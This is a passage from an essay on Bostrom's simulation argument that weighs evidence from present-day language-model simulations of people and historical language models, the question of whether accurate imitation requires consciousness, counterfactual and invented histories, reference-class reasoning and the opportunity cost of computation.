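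Simulated people also know too much. Peng and colleagues found that their twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly when the real participants did not. In one study, people tended to keep whichever option the researchers had preselected, but the twins did not. The twins did show this tendency strongly in a famous older experiment, probably because the model's training data included descriptions of that experiment. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* raises a similar worry that agents simulating real events may simply re-enact them from the model's training text. For example, a model asked to play out the Cuban missile crisis has been trained on many accounts of its peaceful ending.

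### Models that have read nothing recent

The closest current attempt at ancestor simulation is a language model trained only on text written up to a certain date. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth explain in *History LLMs* that historians want such a model because no instruction can fully remove a modern model's knowledge of later events, just as a historian of the Munich Agreement of 1938 cannot forget the war that followed. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) adds that telling a model to ignore later events is especially unreliable when those events are connected to the question only causally. For example, a model playing a banker in 1928 might be unusually cautious about buying shares, even if it never mentions the crash of 1929.

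Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old texts. Göttlich and colleagues in Zurich made Ranke-4B. According to daily.dev, a site for programmers, it comes in five versions, whose training texts stop at 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of Classical Chinese whose texts stop at 1840. One of the largest, talkie, was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1931. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) offers it as a way to simulate talking to someone from the past. In The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* (2026), talkie's answers suggest that a second world war is unlikely and describe 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels.

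Göttlich and colleagues say that such models reproduce the beliefs, uncertainties and moral judgements of a period more reliably than modern models do. They note that Steve Jobs speculated in 1985 about software that would let people ask Aristotle a question, and they think this now seems within reach. They also repeat a warning that these models depend on whose writings survived, which languages dominated and what people later chose to digitize. They see the models as new tools for historians, not as replacements.

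It is difficult to keep modern influence out of a historical language model. The programmer Simon Willison points out that talkie's makers used modern models to help train the version that holds conversations, so that version isn't purely historical. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this by restricting the answers in their conversational training to words found in the historical sources. They also tested their model on 2,344 historical events, partly to check that it contained no information from after 1913.

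*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a broader test, built from 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930. One of its 866 questions asks how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to the beginnings of Western education in India. The expected answer resembles the one the nationalist historian Baman Das Basu gave in 1922, when he wrote that Indians themselves had taken the lead and that Hindu College was older than Macaulay's famous memorandum. A model that credits Macaulay has given a colonial official's answer from the 1880s. The question therefore tests whether a model can take the position of one kind of person in one year, not just sound old-fashioned.

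When models filled gaps in period texts by choosing among possible answers, talkie was right 39.5 percent of the time, against 10.8 percent for a modern model more than five times its size. When they had to write their own answers, commercial models did much better than the historical ones. None of the models was fully convincing. Underwood and colleagues also say it isn't clear whether a model of old texts is also a model of the minds that wrote them, and that the texts are a biased sample of how people behaved.

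More data could improve these models only up to a point, because people in the past left a finite amount of writing. This limit matters less for the ancestor simulations Bostrom imagines, which would compute people's actions from models of their brains and could include people who never wrote anything. Historical models also differ from ancestor simulations in that they answer questions about 1913 without simulating anyone living through that year between questions. That may change, as *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* predicts that historians will combine such models into larger simulations, for example of debates.

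### What present practice is evidence for

Humans started simulating people almost as soon as they could do it cheaply. Within five months of ChatGPT's release, Park and colleagues published Smallville, a simulated town modelled on the computer game *The Sims*. A user can walk around in it as one of the residents. Researchers have since applied the method to policy questions. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) simulates how adults with different skills would judge Canada's national AI strategy. It lists earlier simulations, including a test of universal basic income in a society of more than 10,000 agents and trials of ways to persuade people who are reluctant to be vaccinated.

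Companies that simulate people with language models have attracted large investments. Simile, which three of the interview study's authors helped to found, raised $100 million, and Peng and colleagues mention other startups in the field valued at around $1 billion. Part of the appeal is price. According to *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, an article on the website of the radio station AM 920 The Answer, one provider charges tens of thousands of dollars to put a ten-minute survey to 1,000 people, and synthetic respondents cost far less. Customers were buying digital twins before anyone had tested them thoroughly.

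These simulations are evidence against the simplest explanation for proposition (2), which is that intelligent beings don't care to simulate people. Researchers, companies and players each had their own reasons for running them, without a common plan or unusual devotion to the past. Even the small specialty of historical simulation attracted several independent teams. If humanity kept these habits and gained a mature civilization's computers, it would be surprising if nobody used those computers to simulate people.

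But each of these simulations is a rough model built for a purpose. Their makers left out whatever didn't improve the answer, and often found they could leave out more. Peng and colleagues replaced a record of about 128,000 characters for each person with a summary a tenth as long, and the twins performed about equally well. Park and colleagues removed 80 percent of each interview and lost only 2.3 percentage points of accuracy. If mature civilizations behave like present-day humans, we should expect them to simulate a great many people in simplified form. This is consistent with Saad's forecast that most large simulations will contain no conscious minds.

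We can't infer much from that preference, because researchers can't yet simulate a complete brain. When they could get more detail, they sometimes paid for it, as Park and colleagues did when they gave each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of tests. A company whose simulated customers are too similar and too rational also has a reason to want something closer to a human mind, though it would be satisfied with any model that fixed those faults.

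Peng and colleagues note that language models let researchers simulate dangerous or harmful situations without ethical risk. That advantage would disappear if the simulated people were conscious and could be harmed. Some of today's enthusiasm therefore depends on the belief that these are not real people, and it can't simply be carried over to ancestor simulations. Other users want real people for their own sake. The Pew Research Center accepts that AI may come to imitate people's answers more accurately, but says that the point of polling is to ask real people what they think. A historian with the same attitude might be dissatisfied with even a perfect non-conscious model of 1913, and perhaps with conscious copies too.

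Present practice is weaker evidence about other civilizations. Humans are only one species, and a very social one that told stories about imaginary people long before it had computers. Intelligent beings that evolved from solitary hunters might have much less interest in simulating each other. Humanity is also not yet a mature civilization. A law, a moral discovery or a change in values could stop mature civilizations from running ancestor simulations long after a period of eager experiments like this one.

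Suppose someone gives proposition (2) a probability of one third, split evenly between the possibility that civilizations never want to simulate people and the possibility that something stops them later. If present practice ruled out the first possibility and fitted everything else equally well, their probability for proposition (2) would fall from 33 percent to 20 percent. The real drop should be smaller, because the evidence comes from a single species and concerns models much cruder than ancestor simulations. More enthusiasm of the same kind could not push the figure below 20 percent, because people at our stage would be just as keen to simulate one another if something were going to stop civilizations later.

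## Whether cheaper models without consciousness would serve as well

Simulated people don't necessarily need to feel anything for a researcher to estimate how often a crisis ends in war, or for a guest at a simulated party to enjoy the company. If consciousness takes extra computation and doesn't improve the result, simulators with these aims would use a non-conscious model, which predicts or imitates people without anyone in it having experiences. Because every civilization has the same reason to avoid wasting computation, this could explain proposition (2) without any ban, moral agreement or loss of interest.

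A mature civilization would have computing power to spare, so it might not bother to economize. But a simulator with a fixed amount of computing power can run more histories if each takes less computation, which would matter to one who wants precise estimates or a bigger audience.

### What simulators could leave out

Someone studying the coffee trade could replace the woman who buys a coffee in Lisbon, and all the other customers, with statistics on how many cups are sold each hour and how that number changes with the price and the weather. Hardly anyone would think these statistics had experiences. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, points out that today's planet-scale simulations, such as climate models, treat people only as aggregates. But statistics are of little use to a guest who wants to talk to the woman, or to a researcher whose result may depend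 on one officer's judgement.

The simulator could instead simulate the woman's brain in full and everyone around her as shadow-people, with only enough detail that she notices nothing odd. She would then be the only conscious person in the simulation. Bostrom calls a simulation of a single mind's life a "me-simulation". A full ancestor simulation contains about 100 billion people, so me-simulations would have to outnumber full ones by about 100 billion to one before most simulated people lived in them.

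If shadow-people took no computation, 100 billion me-simulations would take only about as much as one full history. In practice they would take some. Suppose that providing one person with convincing company takes as much computation as simulating ten brains. If simulators divided their computing power equally between the two kinds of simulation, only about one simulated person in twelve would be in a me-simulation. Full simulations produce more conscious people for the same computation because their inhabitants keep one another company. A simulator who needs only one life still uses far less computation with a me-simulation, and creates one conscious person instead of 100 billion.

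Bostrom also mentions that simulators could skip parts of people's mental lives and give them false memories of the missing hours. If the simulators skipped nine-tenths of every day, the same people would exist but would have a tenth of the experience.

The largest reductions in computation might come from learned shortcuts. A program trained on records of human behaviour could produce a waiter's words and movements directly, without simulating his brain. For example, a language model with 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, needs roughly 200 billion operations for each word or piece of a word. Producing three of these a second, about the speed of speech, takes 6 × 10^11 operations per second. Bostrom estimates 10^14 to 10^17 for a brain, which is about 170 to 170,000 times more. Reasoning before each reply would make the reduction smaller, but the model needs no computation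 while the waiter is idle. It is much less clear whether such a waiter could be conscious than whether a table of coffee sales could be.

### How small a convincing world could be

Schwitzgebel thinks that if we are in a simulation, there is a substantial chance that it is small. It might consist of one city, where anyone looking past the edge would see a false screen, and anyone travelling past the edge would vanish and later reappear with false memories of a trip. It might also be brief. Simulating a few dozen people listening to a philosophy talk wouldn't require simulating all of North America, and if some of them checked the sports news on their phones, the simulators could probably fake the news for a few minutes.

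Chalmers asks where the false memories would come from. He concludes from the example of a video call between New York and California that a modern city can't be simulated convincingly without simulating most of the world. He considers whether simulators could get around this with stock images and actors, but doubts that these could produce the vivid memories people have of their families. Simulators might also simulate a person's family in full, the family's friends in less detail, and everybody else as pictures and statistics, but he finds it unclear how a fully simulated sister would then talk to her less detailed friend.

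Chalmers and Schwitzgebel also disagree about whether a whole world would be simpler to simulate than a single city. Chalmers has argued that a global simulation needs only a few simple laws of nature, whereas simulating a city requires constantly coordinating fake news and fake memories. He also thinks the obvious way to produce a convincing fossil record is to simulate the past that left it. Schwitzgebel answers that a planet has simpler laws but many more people and events, and that nobody can say with confidence which would be easier to build.

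Chalmers is more persuasive about research. Editing memories interferes with an experiment, so historians studying the twenty-first century would have good reason to simulate the whole population. Schwitzgebel's city would be enough for a game, whose makers can edit memories freely. But Chalmers's argument shows only that the people outside the city need detailed models, and a learned model might supply the Californian's half of the video call. Chalmers replies that a model good enough to do this is a high-grade simulation of a person, and that it is far from clear whether convincing human behaviour is possible without consciousness.

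### Whether behaviour can come without experience

Greene argues that simulators who want realistic behaviour will create conscious people even if they don't mean to. If simulated people are to behave as real people would, he says, the computations that control them must nearly match those of a human mind. If the right computations are enough for consciousness, as Bostrom assumes, we should expect these people to be conscious.

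The argument is doubtful where it infers nearly the same computations from the same behaviour. One program can play perfect noughts and crosses by working out the consequences of each move, and another by looking up each position in a list. Bostrom assumes that copying a brain's processes in fine detail would produce experiences, but he explicitly avoids assuming that behaving like a human in every situation would be enough, so his assumption doesn't support that inference.

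McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, examines a program that holds conversations by looking up every reply in a table. He argues that the table would have to be exhaustive, which makes it impossible to build. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10^1,431 possible messages of 1,000 characters, but the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Any program that fits into a real computer must therefore work out most of its replies. McDermott also rules out filling the table by having sentient beings act out all the responses. A similar problem could arise for simulators who trained their low-compute models on full simulations, since the full simulations would already have created conscious people.

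Language models can discuss grief or explain a joke, and they are the best available evidence that fluent behaviour doesn't require anything very like a brain. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) write in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* that scientists broadly agree that current AI systems are not conscious but agree much less about why. Seth, Block and Tononi (2026) conclude in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* that AI running on silicon is unlikely to become conscious however intelligent it is.

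In *Unconscious by default?* (2026), the neuroscientist Steve Fleming objects that they define intelligence as performing functions of any kind. They would therefore count any measurable ability in an AI as intelligence and never as evidence of consciousness, so no experiment could prove them wrong. Others think AI consciousness is possible now or fairly soon. ScienceAlert's *Is AI Conscious?* (2026) reports that the biologist Richard Dawkins suggested the chatbot Claude may be conscious. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers in which 25 percent expected conscious AI within ten years and 70 percent by 2100.

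Even if today's language models have no experiences, that doesn't refute Greene's claim, which is about agents that behave as people would. Models that imitate particular people still make large errors, and *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) notes that passing tests of human-likeness increasingly depends on copying style. Correcting those errors might require computations more like ours. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, find that the features many theories associate with consciousness overlap closely with those that general intelligence requires. Better imitations of people could therefore be more likely to be conscious.

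Biological views give another reason why a system might behave like a conscious being without having experiences. Godfrey-Smith suspects that experience depends on electrical oscillations across large parts of the brain, produced by ions moving through cell membranes. A computer can store numbers that describe these oscillations, but he thinks a system must contain the physical process itself, or something very like it, to have experiences. Chalmers answers that the parts of a computer really do affect one another, so a simulation can reproduce the pattern of the oscillations as well as describe it, but the two disagree about whether that pattern is enough for experience.

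Summers and Arvan (2021), in *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments*, give the example of a mercury thermometer. A digital model of one calculates a temperature, but no mercury expands. If experience depends on physical quantities in the same way, people in a digital simulation would have no experiences, or only incoherent ones. They argue that Bostrom isn't entitled to assume the opposite, but don't claim to know that experience does depend on physical quantities in this way.

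Klatzmann and Doerig distinguish two versions of the biological view. In the first, consciousness depends on what living tissue is made of, so a computer could produce identical behaviour without experience. They argue that nobody could test this. If a chip replaced part of a patient's brain and processed information in the same way, the patient would still claim to be conscious, whether or not it was true. In the second, consciousness depends on living tissue processing information in ways that computers can't. Digital people would then never behave exactly as humans do, and a simulator who needed exact behaviour would have to use something biological, which might well be conscious.

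A simulator who needed to know only how often different outcomes occur might still manage with a digital model. Klatzmann and Doerig point out that a computer can't track the exact course of a chaotic system such as the weather for long, but can reproduce its long-run statistics.

If no digital computer can be conscious, Bostrom's first assumption is false, but this does not support proposition (2). Saving computation could explain why civilizations choose not to run ancestor simulations only if computers can be conscious and good imitations of people are possible without consciousness.

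| What consciousness depends on | A learned model that behaves like a person | A digital simulation of a whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Outward behaviour | Conscious | Conscious |
| The computations behind the behaviour | Conscious only if its computations are similar enough | Conscious |
| Living tissue or the physical makeup of the brain | Not conscious | Not conscious |

A simulator could leave out consciousness by choosing a different program only if the view in the middle row is correct. No one knows how similar is "similar enough". Chandaria and colleagues calculated how likely current language models are to be conscious under different theories and readings of the evidence, with illustrative results from below 1 percent to about 80 percent. They say the spread shows how much depends on the assumptions and is not an established range of probabilities.

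### A test for programs that contain nobody

Simulators might create conscious people by accident. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky notes in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008) that astronomers made very accurate predictions once they modelled the planets' movements moment by moment. He suggests that the most accurate model of a human being might similarly be detailed enough to be a person. If asked whether it was conscious, it would say yes for much the same reason a human does. An AI looking for the best explanation of someone's behaviour might create many such models and delete those that predicted badly.

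A simulator who wanted to avoid this would need a way to check a program before running it. Yudkowsky proposed a *nonperson predicate*, a test with two results, "definitely not a person" and "don't know". The test may return "don't know" for any number of harmless programs, but it must never clear a program that is a person. The simulator would run only the programs that the test clears. This is easier than identifying every conscious program, because the simulator only has to recognize some that aren't conscious.

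It is still very hard to devise a test that clears programs as not conscious. *Nonperson predicate*, a short reference article, points out that a test that cleared only rocks would be perfectly safe but useless. A useful test must clear programs complicated enough to predict people, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had no such test. He also argued that a model that represents parts of a person abstractly could still be conscious, because the parts may interact in a way that produces experience. Arbital, a reference site on AI safety, adds that an efficient model might work with a range of possible people instead of one exact person and still do enough of the same computation to be conscious.

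Searching for the best permitted model makes the problem worse. If a rule bans simulated brains, the most accurate program that the rule allows may be a person in some other form. In an extreme example, Arbital argues that even simulations of gravity aren't safe as a class, because an enormous system of orbiting bodies could act as a computer that runs a mind. Testing programs is also risky. A commenter on Arbital pointed out that anyone who runs a program to find out whether it is conscious may already have created a person.

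A mature civilization might understand consciousness well enough to solve these problems and choose non-conscious models wherever they were good enough. Otherwise, it couldn't be sure that its less computationally demanding models lacked consciousness, and it might create a great many people without meaning to. The number of conscious models could be a misleading measure of how much experience they had. A trillion models that were each conscious for one second would have roughly 32,000 years of experience in total, about as much as 630 people who each lived fifty years. The models might also have experiences quite unlike ours, in which case they would not be human-type observers.

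### What happens to f_sim

Non-conscious models add no observers, so they have no direct effect on f_sim, however many there are. Let M be the average number of historical models of every kind that a mature civilization runs, and c the share of them that are full ancestor simulations. The average number of ancestor simulations is then M × c, which can replace f_I × N_I in Bostrom's formula:

f_sim = (f_P × M × c) / (f_P × M × c + 1)

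Suppose that a tenth of civilizations mature and that M is one million. If 99 percent of the models are non-conscious, 99.9 percent of human-type observers are still simulated. Simulated people become a minority only if fewer than one model in 100,000 has a conscious population. If every mature civilization ran one full simulation for every 10,000 non-conscious models, just to check their accuracy, about 91 percent of observers would be simulated.

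Simulating only a few people in full has a larger effect. If every one of the million models covered all of human history but only one person in a million was conscious, simulated people would make up about 9 percent of observers. But if simulators used the saved computation to run a hundred times as many models, the share would rise to about 91 percent.

Saving resources is therefore enough to make proposition (2) true only if models without consciousness replace conscious ones almost completely. They might do so in forecasting and in most games, but not for mourners or for guests who want real company. A few such people in each civilization could be enough to keep simulated people in the majority.

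Whether accurate imitation requires consciousness is the same for every civilization, so it could be the kind of common cause that proposition (2) needs. But someone who concludes from this that they are probably not simulated has to be extremely confident that the models would not be conscious. With the same values for f_P and M, there would be 100,000 simulated people for each unsimulated one if every model were conscious. By Thomas's reasoning about expected numbers, the odds of being simulated are then at least 1,000 to 1 even if the chance that every model is conscious, assuming one is unsimulated, is only 1 percent.

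## Altered, invented and alien histories in place of real ones

Simulators who wanted conscious people might still have no interest in their own ancestors. The Lisbon earthquake of 1 November 1755 is a useful example of what they could run instead. It struck on the morning of All Saints' Day, when the churches were full, and the candles in them helped to start the fires that followed. A mature civilization could simulate four kinds of history:

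- A *faithful reconstruction* follows the records. The earthquake strikes at the recorded hour, and the same streets burn.
- A *counterfactual* starts from the same city and changes one thing. For example, the earthquake comes at three in the morning, when the churches are empty and the candles are out.
- An *invented world* might have a port that never existed, with its own rulers and disasters and perhaps its own laws of nature.
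- An *alien history* follows another species on another planet.

Simulators reconstructing the past always have to guess at what the records leave out, so a run is counterfactual only when they depart from the records on purpose.

### What researchers and players would choose

A faithful reconstruction could show historians what happened in streets with no records, if the simulators guessed well. To learn why the city burned, historians would need altered runs, as in the imagined study of the Cuban missile crisis. *When AI meets counterfactuals* describes a modest version of this method for road accidents. An AI system uses evidence such as security-camera footage to build a detailed 3D reconstruction, then simulates what would have happened if the driver had not been speeding. Each new question about the accident requires another altered version of the reconstruction.

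Using simulations to study what caused an event would produce far more altered histories than faithful ones. Suppose historians want to test 20 possible causes of a fire, each of which can be present or absent. Only one of the roughly one million combinations matches what really happened. Even testing the causes one at a time takes 20 altered histories for each faithful one.

Gan (2025), in *Can simulations aid counterfactual reasoning?*, suggests that this method may have limited reliability because counterfactual statements and simulations follow different logics. On the usual understanding, "If a vehicle had decelerated, snow would have been white" is true, since snow is white anyway. But a simulation of a vehicle contains no snow unless somebody adds it. Historians who moved the earthquake to the night would likewise have to include everything that might affect the outcome, such as where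 the king was sleeping and how much timber the merchants had stored. This is a reason to start from a detailed model of the whole society, with all its people.

Players have much less reason to keep to the records. Real history has a fixed ending, and most people in it have little power and many dull days. A game designer can change all of this, and needs the real past only for customers who want to visit it. Mourners are the main group who would insist on a faithful copy, because they want particular people back.

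An invented world can still contain people like us. World of Warcraft has orcs and magic, but SimCity has ordinary commuters in a city that doesn't exist. A civilization descended from humans might also find it easier to copy human minds into a world with dragons than to design a dragon's mind. Simulators with very different ancestors wouldn't have human minds to copy.

### Whose experiences count

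Counterfactual histories count as ancestor simulations, since Bostrom includes variations on a civilization's past. If the Lisbon earthquake came at night, different people would survive, and couples would meet and conceive children at different times. Within a few generations, nearly everyone there would be someone who never existed in the original history. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* gives a similar reading, in which the focus on ancestor simulations is meant to keep attention on simulations about as large and complex as our universe appears to be, whether or not they repeat the details of history.

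Chalmers's looser standard requires only experiences broadly like ours. The commuters of an invented city would meet it if they were conscious, but the orcs probably wouldn't. A village of humans with working magic is a borderline case. Its people might love, worry and get toothaches as we do, but we can tell that we don't live there because we don't see magic work.

Bostrom prefers to compare observers who resemble one another. The argument treats each person as a random member of a group, which philosophers call a *reference class*. This is reasonable if nothing in a person's experience shows which member they are. If the class included simulated orcs, for example, humans could tell from their own bodies that they were not one of the orcs.

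In his 2025 FAQ, Bostrom also considers what would follow if aliens with no connection to humanity had built the computer that simulates us. He says that whichever civilization built it is our home civilization by definition, so alien simulators are not a separate case. This definition leaves open how much the simulators resemble us. Bostrom accepts that simulators might create many people very different from their own ancestors, and that we could be among them. He sees no clear way to estimate how likely this is, except perhaps by speculating about why anyone would create simulations.

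A civilization descended from something like octopuses could fill its computers with twenty-first-century humans without simulating its own past or any variation on it. The same is true of an expanding AI that simulates humans to predict its rivals, unless humanlike beings built it. Proposition (2) could therefore be true even if nearly all human-type observers were simulated.

| Kind of history | Who would mainly want it | Does it count as an ancestor simulation? | Are its people human-type observers? |
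|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful reconstruction | Mourners | Yes | If the simulators' ancestors were |
| Counterfactual | Researchers | Yes | If the simulators' ancestors were |
| Invented world | Players and artists | No, unless it is close enough to the simulators' past | Some are |
| Alien history | Civilizations preparing to meet others | No | If the species is humanlike |

### How wide to draw the class

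Thomas uses a reference class of people who live on minor variants of twenty-first-century Earth, regardless of who runs the simulation or whose past it resembles. He calls this definition provisional and is willing to change it to make the argument as strong as possible, because the class is not part of his conclusion that he is probably simulated.

The class has to meet two requirements. People must have some idea of how many of its members are simulated, and they must have little other evidence about whether they are simulated themselves. Thomas compares this to a smoker who knows that one smoker in 15 develops lung cancer. The class of all adults would be too wide because it would ignore that this person smokes, while the class of smokers born in the same street on the same day would be too narrow because nobody has statistics for it.

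Meeting one requirement makes the other harder to meet. If a person puts everything they know about themselves into the definition, they have no other evidence left to consider, but if they are unsimulated, few or no simulated people are likely to fit it. If the definition covers most people who have ever lived, many simulated people may fit, but the person will find it hard to judge whether their remaining evidence matters.

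Choosing a narrow class doesn't show that anyone is unsimulated. Suppose a woman in Lisbon has a chipped blue cup. She reasons that later civilizations may simulate her city but will never reproduce that chip, so she must be the original. A simulated woman could reason the same way about her own cup and be wrong. The chip is evidence that she is unsimulated only if such chips are more common in unsimulated kitchens than in simulated ones. Thomas's theorem gives only a minimum for the odds of being simulated. With a very narrow class, that minimum is close to zero, so the true odds could be almost anything.

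Some details are more common in one kind of world, simulated or unsimulated. Bostrom and Greene both thought that people who discover that their own world runs a huge number of simulations should be confident that they are simulated. Thomas answers that most simulated worlds probably don't run many simulations themselves. Suppose an unsimulated world runs 100 worlds, each of those runs 100 more, and the process stops there. Simulated worlds then outnumber the unsimulated one by 10,100 to 1, but 99 percent of them run no simulations. Among worlds that do run simulations, the ratio is only 100 to 1. The discovery should therefore make people in this example less confident that they are simulated, although they should still think it very likely.

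### People who know what they are

Franceschi (2016), in *The Simulation Argument and the Reference Class Problem*, objects that Bostrom's choice of reference class, simulated people who don't know they are simulated, is arbitrary. Franceschi thinks simulators might prefer people who do know, partly because deceiving them seems wrong. Very intelligent simulated people might also work out the truth for themselves. We don't know that we are simulated, so we are not among these people, which Franceschi finds reassuring.

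The idea that simulators would create people who know they are simulated is reassuring only if they would create hardly anyone else. Creating such people doesn't reduce the number who don't know, and Franceschi concedes in a footnote that the worry returns if that number is very large. If simulators told the truth to the inhabitants of 99 percent of a million humanlike worlds, the inhabitants of the other 10,000 would still not know they were simulated.

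Franceschi discusses two more kinds of simulation. In an imperfect simulation, scientists could discover after, say, ten years of research that their world is simulated. In an immersion, someone from the future temporarily lives as a simulated person from the past. He thinks we clearly aren't in an imperfect simulation, and that immersions needn't worry anyone because people would enter them knowingly.

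Neither claim is convincing. We may not have done the ten years of research that would reveal the flaw. And by Franceschi's own description, people in an immersion believe, while it lasts, that the simulated life is their real one. During that time they have experiences like ours, so immersions would add to the amount of simulated human-type experience, even if the people who came out of them were nothing like us.

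### A million worlds, a hundred of them like ours

Suppose no mature civilization cares about its ancestors, but each runs a million simulated worlds for games, art and the study of other species. If only one world in 10,000 is humanlike, each civilization still runs 100 humanlike worlds. If each of those worlds contains about 100 billion people, as many as in human history so far, the civilization has created 10 trillion human-type observers.

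If all civilizations start out humanlike, a tenth of them mature, and each mature one runs an average of 100 humanlike simulations, there are ten simulated humanlike histories for each original one. About 91 percent of human-type observers are then simulated, even though nobody set out to simulate an ancestor. Bostrom's formula for f_sim gives this result only if N_I counts every humanlike simulation, regardless of whose history it depicts. If N_I counts only ancestor simulations, f_sim is zero.

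A wider reference class leads to the same answer if people take all their evidence into account. If the class includes conscious beings of every kind, there are 100,000 simulated worlds for each original one. In this example, every original world is humanlike, but only one simulated world in 10,000 is. Someone who sees that their own world is humanlike should therefore divide the odds of being simulated by 10,000, which reduces them from 100,000 to 1 to 10 to 1. A person who used the wide class and forgot this step would be far too confident of being simulated.

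The result changes if original civilizations are as varied as the simulated ones. Suppose that only one original civilization in 10,000 is humanlike. Out of 10,000 originals, 1,000 mature and together run a billion simulated worlds, of which 100,000 are humanlike. Only one of the originals is humanlike, so the odds that a humanlike world is simulated are 100,000 to 1. The rarity of humanlike worlds among simulations therefore lowers the odds of being simulated only if such worlds are more common among originals. A representative survey of possible rivals would reproduce the real proportions, so it would not lower the odds in this way. Games could shift the proportions either way, depending on what players like.

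Someone who expects mature civilizations to lose interest in their ancestors can't conclude from this alone that we are unsimulated. They must also be fairly sure that almost none of these civilizations will create people like us for any other reason. In the example where all civilizations start out humanlike, suppose a person thinks, assuming they are unsimulated, that there is a one in ten chance that mature civilizations behave as described, and that otherwise nobody simulates people like us. The expected number of simulated humanlike histories for each original is then one. By Thomas's reasoning, this person should think they are at least as likely to be simulated as not.

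## What else the computation could be used for

A civilization could have all the motives described so far and still never simulate people like us, because it prefers to use its computers for something else. The *opportunity cost* of a simulation is what the civilization gives up by running it. Unless computing power is infinite, running simulations has an opportunity cost for every civilization, so this could be the common cause that proposition (2) requires.

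### What a human history costs

By Bostrom's figures, simulating a complete human history would take at most about 1.5 × 10^37 operations. The main uncertainty is how many operations a brain performs per second, for which Bostrom cites two estimates. One starts from the processing of contrast in the retina, which engineers had already reproduced, and scales up to the whole brain, giving 10^14. The other multiplies the number of synapses by how often they fire, giving 10^16 to 10^17. Simulating sensory input adds almost nothing, since the senses supply at most about 10^8 bits per second.

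Even at the high estimate of the computation needed for one human history, Bostrom's planetary computer could run about 67,000 histories every second. At his own lower total, it could run a million. He adds that a mature civilization might build an astronomical number of these computers.

Thomas says that our descendants could run enormous numbers of simulations with negligible resources, "and even on a whim", but that ability would not give them a reason to do so. Most people could afford ten thousand buttons and will never own that many. The price matters only to someone who wants the buttons, and even that person may prefer to spend the money on something else.

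A mature civilization would have many other uses for its computation. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom estimated how much computation an expanding civilization could eventually carry out. *How big is the cosmic endowment*, an extract from the book, explains that he multiplies the power of a computer running on nearly all the light of one star by the number of stars that probes could reach at half the speed of light. The result is at least 10^85 operations, which *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary, equates with 10^58 human lives. It would also be enough for about 7 × 10^47 complete human histories.

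A civilization with better uses for its computation might still simulate some humans, just as people with better things to do than watch television still watch some. One commenter on the extract predicts that we will probably "have better things to do than simulate humans", but that would rule out such simulations only if the other uses remained better however much computation had already been used for them.

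### Goals that can always use more

*How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a post about how good the future could be, calls a view of value *unbounded* if it sets no upper limit on attainable value. On some of these views, value rises roughly in proportion to the resources available. For an AI with a goal like this, each additional operation is at least as useful as the last.

Suppose an AI wants only to play as many games of chess against itself as possible, and each game takes the same amount of computation. If R is its total computation, s is what it spends on simulating people, and c is the number of games it can play per operation, it will play

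c × (R − s)

games. If the simulations don't help it play chess, the best value of s is zero, whatever the size of R. Becoming a trillion times richer makes no difference, because each simulation still costs the AI as many games as before. Nor would a slight fondness for history change this, if it valued each operation spent on history at a constant amount below what it got from chess.

The AI would still run simulations that increased the number of games it could eventually play. Surveying possible rivals with 100,000 runs of 150 years each would take about 2 × 10^41 operations. That is about two parts in 10^44 of the 10^85 operations at stake, so the survey would be worthwhile if it improved the AI's prospects by more than that fraction. An AI with an insatiable goal may have a stronger instrumental motive to run simulations than a contented one, since it has more to gain from every extra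 galaxy. But it also has more reason to save computation, and would choose a model without conscious people if that gave equally useful answers with fewer operations.

### Wants that can be satisfied

Humans usually want many things and care less about each as they get more of it. A simple way to represent a civilization like this is to let the value of its computation be

V = w₁ ln(x₁) + w₂ ln(x₂) + … + wₙ ln(xₙ),

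where each x is the computation spent on one want and each w is how much the civilization cares about that want. The logarithm makes every doubling of x equally valuable, so an extra operation is worth less the more a want has already received. If the weights add up to 1, the civilization does best by giving each want a share of its computation equal to that want's weight. If ancestor simulations have a weight of one trillionth, they receive 10^73 of the 10^85 operations. This is enough for about 7 × 10^35 human histories.

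The formula slightly favours simulation, because it treats leaving any want without computation as infinitely bad. More realistically, the first ancestor simulation has some modest value, and the civilization runs it only once its other projects have so much computation that adding a little more would be worth less than the simulation. A civilization with little computation might never reach that point, but one with a lot is likely to, provided that all its other wants become less pressing as it satisfies them.

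Some wants can be satisfied completely. A historian who needs a thousand runs to answer a question has no use for another thousand. If everyone in a civilization had only wants of this kind, some of its computers would eventually sit idle, and running ancestor simulations on them would take no computation away from other uses. N_I would then depend on how many simulations people wanted, and hardly at all on how much computation each one required.

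### Happier minds for the same computation

On his website, HedWeb, the philosopher David Pearce considers the suggestion that beings who value life as most humans do might replay as many ancestral lives as possible. He answers that, unless their computing power were infinite, every simulation would take the place of another world they could have run, and that they would do better to run as many of the best possible paradises as they could.

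Suppose a mind designed for happiness needs as much computation as a human brain but is twice as happy as a human. Simulating human history would then produce half as much happiness as using the same computation to simulate a paradise of these minds. The difference could be far larger. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, allows for future simulations whose experiences are 100 million times as intense as typical ones on Earth.

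The argument works even if the designed minds are only 1 percent happier. A simulator that wants the greatest total happiness has an insatiable goal, so it would still give them all its computation, apart from any it used to run human histories for information. The people in its paradises would add little or nothing to f_sim either, because their experiences would hardly resemble ours if their lives were as good as technology allowed.

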